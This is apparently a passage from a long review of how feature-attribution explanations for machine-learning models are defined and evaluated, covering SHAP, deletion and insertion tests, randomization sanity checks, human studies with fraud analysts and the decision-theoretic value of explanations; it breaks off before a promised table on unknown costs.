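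The theorem leaves several options open. When a model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough for a fairly reliable check of whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. The analyst's question often takes far fewer runs. The software needs to run the model only once to find out whether a payment would have passed with a matching address.

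The theorem also does not show that SHAP incorrectly measures how far a feature moved the score from the average. That is a different question from what would happen if the feature changed a little.

### Whether disagreement means there is no question

That distinction creates a problem for Bordt and colleagues' argument. Attribution methods that give different results cannot all formalize the same concept, but each could still formalize a different one. The mean and median of a country's incomes can be far apart, for example, and both have an interpretation. In the example of purchases and failed passwords, each ranking correctly answered a question that an analyst might well ask.

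For some models, SHAP also has a simple meaning. If the fraud score is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, then the marginal SHAP value of the amount is the number of points this payment received for its amount, minus the average number that payments receive for theirs. Most people could understand that after hearing it once. Günther and colleagues themselves call such models the prime example of where SHAP should count as successful.

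When features interact or occur together, a SHAP value is harder to interpret. The conditional value of 0.25 was an average of two clear answers. Learning the address first raises the expected score by 0.5, and learning it after the card does not change it. Nobody who asks about the address wants the average of those two situations. But Bordt and colleagues accept that p-values have an interpretation, even though reading one correctly involves imagining many repetitions of an experiment that took place once, so it seems inconsistent to reject SHAP merely because the question it answers is complicated. A better reason for doubt is that scientists have a use for the question a p-value answers, whereas it is hard to name a decision that depends on an average over the orders in which features might be revealed.

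Defenders of SHAP can also argue by derivation, which is one of the two kinds of argument that Bordt and colleagues recommend. Once v is fixed, Shapley's formula is the only way to divide the total that satisfies four requirements. The shares must add up to the total, features that play the same role must get the same share, a feature that never changes anything must get zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in the two games.

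The argument for Shapley values is weaker than Cox's, for three reasons. First, it settles how to divide the total but not how to define v, and in the worked example, changing v turned a 0 into 0.25. Second, the requirements apply to v, not to the model. Janzing and colleagues point out that the conditional version gives credit to the billing address, which the model ignores, even though one requirement is that a feature that changes nothing gets zero. Third, a similar list of requirements leads to Integrated Gradients, a different method with different results.

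One could also ask why anyone's idea of importance should include these requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues partly blame completeness for the failures they found, because attributions that add up to a meaningful total need not show how the model would respond to a change. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. This would be reassuring if we had independent reasons to accept the axioms, but agreement among methods that share assumptions is not the kind of convergence that supported the definition of computability.

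Bordt and colleagues are therefore right to criticize the usual claim that attributions reveal which features were "important". They go too far if they mean that no attribution method answers a clear question, because some do, provided that the paper specifies the version and the comparison, and the model is simple enough for the answer to mean something to its reader.

### Explanations as answers to why-questions

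A rival view starts from the person who wants the explanation. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other, and defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller notes that people who ask such questions usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, although they often leave the alternative unstated. They expect one or two relevant causes, not the full list, and which causes are relevant depends on the alternative and on what they already know. By this standard, a complete account of what influenced a score is only material from which an explanation could be selected. Miller argues that much of the research on explainable AI provides only this material.

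An analyst who asks "Why did this payment score 580?" may mean one of several things. The analyst may want to know why it did not score below 500 and go through, which a counterfactual answers. Or the analyst may have just released a payment that looked the same and want to know why this one is different, in which case comparing the two directly would help. Or the same customer may have passed last week, and the analyst wants to know what has changed. A SHAP value that compares the payment with the average of all payments answers none of these questions very well.

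People are good at guessing the intended alternative from context, but software has less information to use. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) compares how people and language models infer the alternative, and concludes from the differences that chatbot users may need to state it explicitly.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, make the listener's needs part of the definition of a good explanation. They describe the listener as facing a decision problem, a choice among actions whose rewards depend on the true state of the world. They measure how good an explanation is by the listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus the expected reward from acting on what the listener already believed.

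In an example from Harding and colleagues, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour who also has a thatched roof asks why. The neighbour does not know whether thatch causes fires, drought does, either is enough, or it takes both. The answer "because the roof was thatched" settles whether the neighbour should replace their own roof. "Because of the drought" may be equally true, but it leaves open whether the thatch played any part. Harding and colleagues require an explanation to state a cause, so not everything that improves a decision counts as one. They allow the decision problem to be abstract, such as how to control similar events in future, so their account covers people who are merely curious.

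Bordt and colleagues reply that the resemblance between human and algorithmic explanations is superficial. In their view, algorithmic explanations are just summary numbers, but the word "explanation" has encouraged researchers to expect the benefits of a conversation from them, such as trust and general understanding. They think any single statistic is unlikely to capture goals this broad. Except for counterfactuals, they expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts, since nobody expects untrained people to interpret an F-statistic (a number used to compare statistical models).

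The reply is a good answer to inflated expectations. It is less helpful to a paper that claims to help fraud analysts, because if SHAP requires training in data science, an analyst with a minute per payment is probably the wrong audience. The two views also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Bordt and colleagues agree that methods should start from intuitive human questions, and Miller's research is a good source of them. The why-question view helps in choosing a question that the analyst has, while the comparison with statistics is more useful for checking whether a formula answers it.

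### Getting the question out of a paper

The question a method answers is usually easier to find in its formula or algorithm than in the paper's introduction, where phrases like "explains the model's decision" appear. It helps to describe the output in a sentence that avoids the words "importance", "contribution" and "relevance". For an attribution method, the description has to include what the input is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, stresses that most of them compute quantities relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these quantities are not causal effects without assumptions that papers rarely state.

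For a paper that applies marginal SHAP to fraud, the question might be: "How far did each detail of this payment move its score from the average score of all payments, averaged over the orders in which one could fill in the details?" This comparison seems odd, because the analyst sees only payments that scored between 500 and 617 and already knows that they are riskier than average. A comparison with payments that scored just under 500 would be closer to what the analyst wants to know, and one of the versions that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list would allow it.

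The next step is to try the method on a model so simple that the right answer is obvious, such as either of the two small models above. If the method gives 0.25 to a feature that the model ignores, it does not answer the question "Which inputs did the model use?", even if the paper says it does. If it gives 0 to the only feature in the model, a reader cannot take 0 to mean "irrelevant". A careful paper warns its readers about such misreadings.

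There may also be a more direct way to answer the question. Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who wants to know whether a model is fair should measure its fairness rather than try to infer it from attributions. Similarly, the simplest way to find out what would happen with a different address is to change the address and run the model again.

Sometimes the reader can't find a question that the method answers. The reader may be able to propose one, but it is then the reader's own hypothesis, and the paper's experiments may not test it. Without a question, no answer can be correct, so a high benchmark score cannot show that the explanations are right. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median summarizes a distribution better, which is absurd because the two are useful for different things.

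An experiment may show that fraud analysts make better decisions with a method even if it doesn't answer a clear question. But nobody would know what the analysts had learned from it, so there would be little reason to expect the same benefit with another model or another kind of fraud.

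## What automatic scores show about human understanding

A paper that has stated its question still has to show that its method answers it correctly. Most papers rely on automatic scores, which a computer can calculate without any participants. Many also treat a better score as a sign that people will understand the model better. Few experiments have tested this assumption, and their results only partly support it.

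### Deletion and insertion tests

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two widely used scores for explanations of image classifiers. The deletion test removes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step. If confidence falls quickly, the model relied on those pixels. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to the average confidence across the steps. A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

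The same tests work on payments. Suppose a fraud score starts at 100 points, goes up by 400 if the card, the billing address or both are foreign, and goes up by another 80 if the device is new. A payment with all three features scores 580. The computer removes a feature by replacing it with its usual value (a domestic card, a domestic address or a known device). Two explanation methods rank the card first, but method A ranks the address second and method B ranks the device second.

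| Features removed or restored | Deletion, method A | Deletion, method B | Insertion, method A | Insertion, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 | 580 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 580 | 580 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 180 | 500 | 500 | 580 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 580 | 580 |
| Average | 360 | 440 | 420 | 440 |

Method A does better on deletion and method B does better on insertion, although neither misdescribes the model. Either the card or the address is enough to add the 400 points, so the score doesn't fall much until both are removed. A method therefore does better on deletion if it lists both of them early, and better on insertion if it lists the device right after the card. A paper that reports only one of the two tests may be reporting the one on which its method scores better.

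A deletion test can refute the claim that an explanation lists everything that keeps the score high. If the score stayed at 580 after the computer removed every listed feature, the list would at least be incomplete. But a flat step in the curve does not show that the model does not use a feature. In the example, removing the card alone does not change the score, even though the model uses it.

The result also depends on how the test removes parts of the input. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that removal can introduce false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch of the photo on a blank canvas as a balloon. For insertion, they reduce this problem by starting from a blurred image. For deletion, they paint over the pixels in a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what was in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Payments have a similar problem. A domestic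 card with a foreign address may never occur in practice, and nobody knows whether the model's score for such a payment means anything. Some researchers retrain the model after each removal so that its training includes such inputs, but they are then testing a series of new models.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports tests of five attribution methods on four datasets. Removing the same share of the input could affect one class much more than another, and the best way of removing it varied with the dataset and the model. The same could happen with payments. Replacing features with their usual values makes a suspicious payment look honest, but a payment that already looked honest will still look honest, whatever order the explanation suggests for replacing them. An average score over both kinds of payment would mostly reflect how many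 of each the test contained.

### Stability and sparsity

Stability scores measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use the formula

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

where φ is the list of attributions, f is the model's score, ε is a small change to the input x, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. If the amount of a payment changed by one cent, the score stayed the same and the list of reasons was completely different, an analyst would be right to distrust the list.

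However, a method that returned the same list for every payment would be perfectly stable. And a correct explanation sometimes has to change suddenly. In the decision tree that Weerts and colleagues described, payments just below and just above $10,000 go down different branches, so two such payments could get the same score for different reasons. The formula would then divide a large change in the explanation by a number close to zero, and the method would get a very poor stability score even though both explanations were correct.

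Sparsity scores measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the sum of the attributions' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if one feature gets all the attribution, 2 if four features share it equally, and about 7.3 if all 54 features in their fraud dataset do. Such a score can refute a claim that a method gives short explanations, but it doesn't show whether they are true. A method that attributed every fraud prediction to the transaction amount alone would get the best possible score.

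### Overlap with a known answer

If researchers know which part of the input matters, they can check whether the explanation points to it. With photographs, they often compare a heatmap with a box that people have drawn around the object. In the "pointing game", the heatmap scores a hit if its hottest point is inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a model may recognize a car partly by the road underneath it. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the road would lose points, because the box shows what people consider relevant. Partly for this reason, they preferred tests without human judgement.

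Researchers can avoid the problem by planting the answer in the training data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), the researchers labelled customer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. The articles were now the only clue to the label, so a model trained on these reviews must have relied on them to reach its accuracy of over 97%. The researchers then examined the model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes at one stage of the calculation and which some researchers read as explanations. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In this model, at least, the attention weights did not pick out the words that mattered.

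Planted answers are less decisive when the model could have used something else, or only part of the planted pattern, and still been highly accurate. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer and colleagues (2025) compare overlap with deletion on artificial curves. The two scores can disagree, even though removing the part that distinguishes the classes should harm the prediction, because overlap compares the explanation with the data and deletion compares it with the model. If the model had learned to use only the left half of a planted peak, an explanation that highlighted just that half could score well on deletion and poorly on overlap.

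### The randomization check and its corrections

Some explanations may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that certain heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. They proposed two checks. The first replaces a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. The second trains another network of the same design on images with shuffled labels. A heatmap that shows what the original network learned should change in both cases.

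When the network's weights were made random, heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, hardly did. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had become random, but the parts marked as counting for and against the prediction had changed completely.

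The merchant's random forest has no weights of this kind, but its engineers could still retrain it on payments with shuffled fraud labels. If the analysts' lists of reasons stayed the same, the lists could not be describing what the model had learned about fraud. The check is most useful for showing that a method is unsuitable for a particular purpose.

Later work has shown that the similarity scores are easy to misread. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when an image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that a heatmap of random noise gets an almost perfect result, because two random patterns aren't similar to each other. Gradients are noisy too, which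 may be partly why they did so well.

The other problem is that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph, the randomized network will not respond to it either. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the lake blank before and after randomization, so some similarity between the two heatmaps is correct. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the images, in a variant of the deletion test, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods that had beaten it on randomization.

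*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still calls the randomization checks necessary, though not sufficient, for an attribution method to count as an explanation. That is right if it means that an explanation must depend on the model, but the corrections show that a method can fail a particular version of the check for other reasons. Recent papers tend to use the check more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of automatic scores, describes a version that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the result steadier. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the check as one diagnostic among several. One of its methods produced almost identical heatmaps after the network's last three layers were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The problems Binder and colleagues describe could explain some similarity, but hardly that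 much. Those layers turn detected features into a choice of class, so a heatmap that stays the same when they are randomized is unlikely to show why the network chose one class over another.

### Early studies with images

Even if all these scores agreed, they would measure only the explanation and the model. Two studies from 2021 compared such scores with how people performed.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had 1,150 online participants learn to predict an image classifier's answers on one of three tasks. Participants practised on images with heatmaps from one of six methods, then predicted the answers for new images without heatmaps. Other groups practised with no heatmaps, or with heatmaps unrelated to the classifier. In one task, the classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. By the end, participants who had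 practised with Grad-CAM predicted the classifier's answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had practised without heatmaps. Some methods also helped on a task with leaves, but none helped on a task with two species of fox. Better deletion scores did not go with better predictions by participants, and on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. With only six methods and three tasks, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

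Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. They tested three overlap scores, including the pointing game, but not deletion. The correlations between these scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. But they calculated these correlations only on images the classifier had labelled correctly, where anyone who always accepted its answer would have been right every time. The correlations might have been stronger on images it had labelled incorrectly. People could recognize most of the objects without help, and on everyday images, heatmaps from a program that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM.

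### An experiment that varied correctness directly

Both studies compared existing methods, whose heatmaps differ in more than faithfulness. Some are smooth and others speckled, so a faithful method could still be hard to read. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the experiment with peaks and valleys in noisy curves, Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the heatmaps themselves. They made some fully correct and, in others, slid the marked stretch sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place, keeping the colours and smoothness the same.

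Each of the 200 participants saw only one kind of heatmap, and none had prior knowledge of the subject. The test was forward simulation, which measures only one of several possible outcomes. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
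| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants were about 15 percentage points less accurate with the 70% correct heatmaps than with the fully correct ones. The heatmaps were otherwise alike and participants were randomly assigned to them, so this is good evidence that the heatmap errors caused the difference.

The first step, from 100% to 85%, was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This is unfortunate, because Baer and colleagues think rival explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much. From 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and they could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold, somewhere above 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing that it could hardly fall further, so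 a steady decline would also have levelled off there.

Errors in the heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right.

Of the 14 people who named the rule under perfect heatmaps, 12 were among the 23 high scorers on prediction. The other 11 high scorers named a wrong pattern or none. They may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, or they may have learned to match shapes without forming any idea of what the AI was doing. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the heatmap, not the curve, when asked what pattern the AI used.

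People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 70% and 55% groups, where most people were close to guessing, around 40% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Ratings were related to accuracy only in the fully correct group, and the relationship there was weak to moderate.

The experiment used no real model. Its AI always followed the planted rule, so a correct heatmap was right about both the AI and the data. In practice, an explanation may correctly describe a bad rule, and the experiment does not show how people would respond to that. It also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the 70% heatmaps were merely useless or made things worse by drawing attention to the wrong place.

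The percentages also measure overlap with the true region, and nobody knows how they translate into deletion scores. Baer and colleagues could not have set a deletion score to exactly 85%, because the score depends on the model and on how parts of the input are removed. Their results therefore support checking for large errors, but they offer little help in judging whether a slightly better deletion score would make any difference to an analyst.

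### Scores, ratings and decisions in risk reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested automatic scores in a setting closer to the merchant's. They compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets covering card payments, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw the model's score, a chart of the four largest attributions and a few sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Some cases came without an explanation. For each case, participants decided whether it was a risk and rated their confidence. When there was an explanation, they also said whether it was clear or confusing.

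The table gives two of the automatic scores and the estimated effects on people. The effects are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds were one and a half times as high. Accuracy and confidence are compared with cases without an explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation. The deletion score here measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed.

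| How SHAP fills in missing features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| With average values | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| With uniformly random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| From all cases (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
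| From all cases, each feature separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| From counterfactuals | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| From cases with a particular output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

People found the version with the best deletion score the most confusing. The version in the last row had the best insertion score and the sparsest explanations, but it was the least stable and people found it confusing too. The version they found clearest did not come first on either automatic score in the table.

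Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked case by case whether the automatic scores predicted the ratings, allowing for the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's experience. None of the scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. But the chart always showed four features, so reviewers could not see how the method had treated the rest. Sparser explanations might have done better with a different display.

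This is decent evidence that automatic scores do not predict what people think of an explanation. The analysis compared the scores with people's ratings, not with the accuracy of their decisions, so the scores could still predict better decisions. People can find an explanation confusing and still decide correctly with it.

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the highest estimate, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they might be right 77% to 87% of the time with it. The study therefore gives no good reason to expect an improvement, but an improvement large enough for a merchant to pay for is still possible.

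Confidence went up, with all eight estimates above 1, and the effect is clearest for the versions that used average values, similar cases and counterfactuals. To make the explanations fast enough, the researchers had trained networks to approximate each version of SHAP. The counterfactual explanations raised people's confidence even though their network picked the same top feature as a slower, more careful calculation only 53% of the time.

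Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a severe risk of automation bias, their term for trusting the model more without deciding better. The risk is plausible, but they inferred it from the rise in confidence, and a confident person may also overrule the model. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and they do not report how often people did that with and without explanations. Reviewers were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth, but that could be because they followed the model or because those cases were hard for everyone.

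### What automatic scores are good for

The main argument for automatic scores is that they are cheap enough to run on every variant of a method, while tests on fraud analysts are too expensive for that. The argument is weaker when the participants can be lay people, because those tests can cost much less. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one of their tasks at about $50, and Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each.

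Using scores to filter out bad methods is sensible, but a careless filter could also remove good ones. Discarding every method that failed the original randomization check would have removed Guided Backpropagation, which did well when Binder and colleagues covered up parts of the images. The safest grounds for rejecting a method are results that contradict its paper's claims. If a paper claims that its explanations show what the model learned about fraud, but they stay the same after training on shuffled labels, the claim is wrong and there is no need to test the explanations with analysts. Long explanations are not grounds for rejecting a method unless its paper claimed they would be short.

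Researchers need more evidence before they can use a score as a stand-in for human performance. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", which treats properties such as stability and sparsity as hypotheses and tests, for each task, whether they predict how well people perform it. At the merchant, researchers could prepare explanations with clearly different deletion scores but the same layout, and see whether analysts catch more fraud with the better-scoring ones. If so, the merchant could use the score to narrow down similar methods for the same job, and have analysts test only the best few.

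The evidence would not automatically apply to another task or to a very different kind of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not think that such scores can fully replace tests on people. Researchers would also have to repeat the check from time to time, because once people start designing methods to score well, some methods will do so for the wrong reasons, as random noise does on the randomization check.

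## Working out how much an explanation could improve a decision

Before paying fraud analysts to test an explanation, a researcher should ask how much the analysts' decisions could improve. If they already decide nearly as well as their information allows, even an excellent explanation will make no visible difference, and the researcher may wrongly blame the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the room for improvement, using decision theory's methods for valuing information.

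### Specifying the decision

The researcher first has to say exactly what the decision is, which takes four ingredients:

- the state *s*, which is the unknown fact that determines the right choice (the payment is fraudulent or honest)
- the possible actions *a* (block or release)
- the utility *u(a, s)*, a number for how good each action is in each state
- the information *V* that the decision-maker has, and how often each state occurs with each piece of information.

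To define the utility, a researcher has to state how bad each kind of mistake is. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy that finds nothing is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth some amount ε in between. The best policy is then to order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is at least ε.

Next, the researcher imagines an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant frequencies, works out probabilities correctly and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. With information V, this reasoner achieves on average

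R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

The inner expectation is the average utility of an action given the information, and the outer one averages over all cases. Someone with no information about individual cases has to take the same action every time, and R(∅) is the average utility of the best such action.

Suppose 30% of the payments sent to analysts are fraudulent, twice the true rate at the merchant. The payments come in two types that anyone can tell apart on the screen. Type A makes up 40% of the payments, and 60% of type A payments are fraudulent. Type B makes up the other 60%, and 10% of type B payments are fraudulent. Utility is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so average utility equals accuracy.

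| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| Type B | 6% | 54% | 60% |
| All payments | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Releasing every payment is right for the 70% that are honest, so R(∅) is 0.70. If an ideal reasoner sees the type, it blocks type A payments and releases type B payments. This is right for the 24% of payments that are fraudulent and type A and the 54% that are honest and type B, so the score is 0.78.

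Suppose an analyst blocks three quarters of type A payments, choosing them no better than chance, and releases all of type B. This analyst correctly blocks 18% of all payments and correctly releases 4% from type A and 54% from type B, for an accuracy of 0.76. The highest accuracy anyone can achieve with this information is 0.78, so an explanation can add at most 0.02. An experiment would need a very large sample to detect that.

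### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. Here X is everything the screen shows about a case, D is the decision a person makes without the explanation, and B is the average utility real people achieve.

| Value | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08 |
| Human-complementary | R(D and X) − R(D) | 0.78 − 0.76 = 0.02 |
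| Behavioral | B(with explanation) − B(without) | at most 0.02 |

The theoretic value is how much an ideal reasoner gains from knowing the details of individual cases. If it is close to zero, one fixed policy works about as well as careful study of each case, and the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

The human-complementary value leaves out the value of information that people's decisions already contain. An ideal reasoner who saw only the analyst's decisions could do no better than copy them and score 0.76. Seeing the type as well would raise the score to 0.78. Researchers can estimate this value before building the explanation, but they need people's decisions on a set of cases.

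Only the behavioral value requires an experiment with the explanation itself. It can be negative, because an explanation can make people's decisions worse. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the first two values before running the experiment, then judging the size of the measured effect against them.

The behavioral value can exceed the human-complementary value. Suppose a nervous analyst blocks all of type A and half of type B, and so scores 0.54. An ideal reasoner who saw these decisions would ignore them, release everything and score 0.70, which makes the human-complementary value 0.08. But an explanation that turned the nervous analyst into an ideal one would add 0.24. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioral value can exceed even the theoretic value when people start out worse than the best fixed policy. For planning an experiment,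 the more useful limit is R(X) minus people's current score. Much of that possible gain may not depend on explanations, since the nervous analyst would gain 0.16 of that 0.24 just from being told to release everything.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

None of the formulas for an ideal reasoner mentions the explanation. SHAP, LIME and similar methods compute an explanation from the input and the model's prediction, and the model computes the prediction from the input. Someone who had the input and unlimited powers of reasoning would therefore gain nothing from either:

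R(input, prediction and explanation) = R(input)

This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. Processing information without adding anything new about the state cannot make it more valuable. In the example, the message "type A raised the score" is useless to someone who can see that the payment is type A and knows that 60% of such payments are fraudulent. The fraud score is useless to that person too, which shows that the ideal reasoner is very different from an analyst with a minute per payment.

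The result assumes that the decision-maker can see all of the model's inputs. If those inputs include the device's use in an earlier fraud, and the screen doesn't show this, a list of reasons that mentions the device gives the decision-maker new evidence. The merchant could get the same benefit by adding the device's history to the screen.

Otherwise, an explanation can only help people make better use of what they already have. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could work. Some people take in the information imperfectly. An analyst may skim past the shipping address, and a red label next to it makes it easier to notice. Others know the facts but do not use them to make the best choice. They can compare the reasons for the model's prediction with their own and decide whether to trust it. For example, an analyst who sees that a high score rests mostly on a foreign shipping address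 can reasonably discount the score if they know that people often send gifts abroad in December.

Neither works for people who know nothing about the subject or about how well the model performs, because they have no basis for judging the reasons. They need a direct statement about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such estimates as explainable AI.

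Hullman thinks every paper that proposes a method should name a task and say how people would use the explanation to do it better. In another essay, *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, Hullman complains that researchers who call for more "actionable" work are reinventing tools from decision theory.

### Two experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments, with very different results.

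The first is from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Lai and Tan asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the rest. Each version of the display had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a simple model was right 87% of the time. Accuracy was 61.9% for participants who saw the model's answer, and 72.5% for those who also saw a heatmap highlighting the ten words with the most weight in the model. Another group saw the model's answer with the same number of words highlighted at random.

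In the reanalysis, real heatmaps added 0.10 to accuracy compared with the model's answer alone, and random heatmaps added 0.07.

Giving the same answer every time would have scored 0.50, and the model's accuracy shows that a score of at least 0.87 was possible from the text of the reviews. People who saw only the model's answer scored at least 0.25 below what was possible, and the heatmaps closed less than half of that gap.

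But most of the gain also appeared with random heatmaps, which say nothing about why the model gave its answer. The likely reason is that any highlighting made the answer look better founded, so people followed it more often, and it was usually right. Lai and Tan report that people followed the model on 78.7% of reviews with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. Someone who followed it on 78.7% of reviews, regardless of whether it was right, would expect an accuracy of

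0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

The group with real heatmaps scored 0.725, so how often people followed the model can explain nearly all of the group's accuracy, and skill at catching the model's mistakes can explain little. Lai and Tan also compared how often people followed the model's correct and incorrect answers. The difference was statistically significant with random heatmaps but not with real ones. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the model was wrong on only about one review in eight.

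The remaining 0.03 is the best estimate of what the content of the heatmaps contributed. Even this may not reflect understanding, because sensible-looking highlights may be more persuasive than random ones. There is some evidence that the highlighted words were informative, since people who saw them without the model's answer did slightly better than people who saw only the review. One participant had noticed in a practice example that the fake review was full of "my" and "I".

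A merchant whose model is much better than its analysts might be happy with a display that makes them follow it more, but it could get that without a heatmap. Telling participants that the model was about 87% accurate raised their accuracy to 74.6%, slightly more than the heatmap did. However, people also followed the model more when the researchers told them that it was only 50% accurate. A display that makes people follow the model more in this way would reduce accuracy if the model were worse than the people using it. So a paper that reported only the rise from 61.9% to 72.5% would have shown that its heatmaps improved decisions on this task, but not that they did so by explaining the model.

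In the second experiment, people classified the sentiment of reviews with a model's help. Guo and colleagues found that the model's explanations had almost no effect, and that little improvement had been attainable. The near-zero effect is therefore weak evidence against the explanations, though the same result on the hotel reviews would have been a clear failure.

The benchmark can also show how much of the available information people fail to use. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the attainable information value, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's prediction before judging, their judgements still contained only about 30%, less than half of what the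 predictions contained. A good explanation could have helped them, although simply adopting the AI's prediction would have helped too.

### Unknown costs

The calculation depends on the utility, but a merchant may not know what its mistakes cost. Losing a good customer, for instance, is hard to price. The table shows how the value of seeing the type changes with the cost of releasing a fraudulent payment, assuming that blocking an honest one costs 1 unit.

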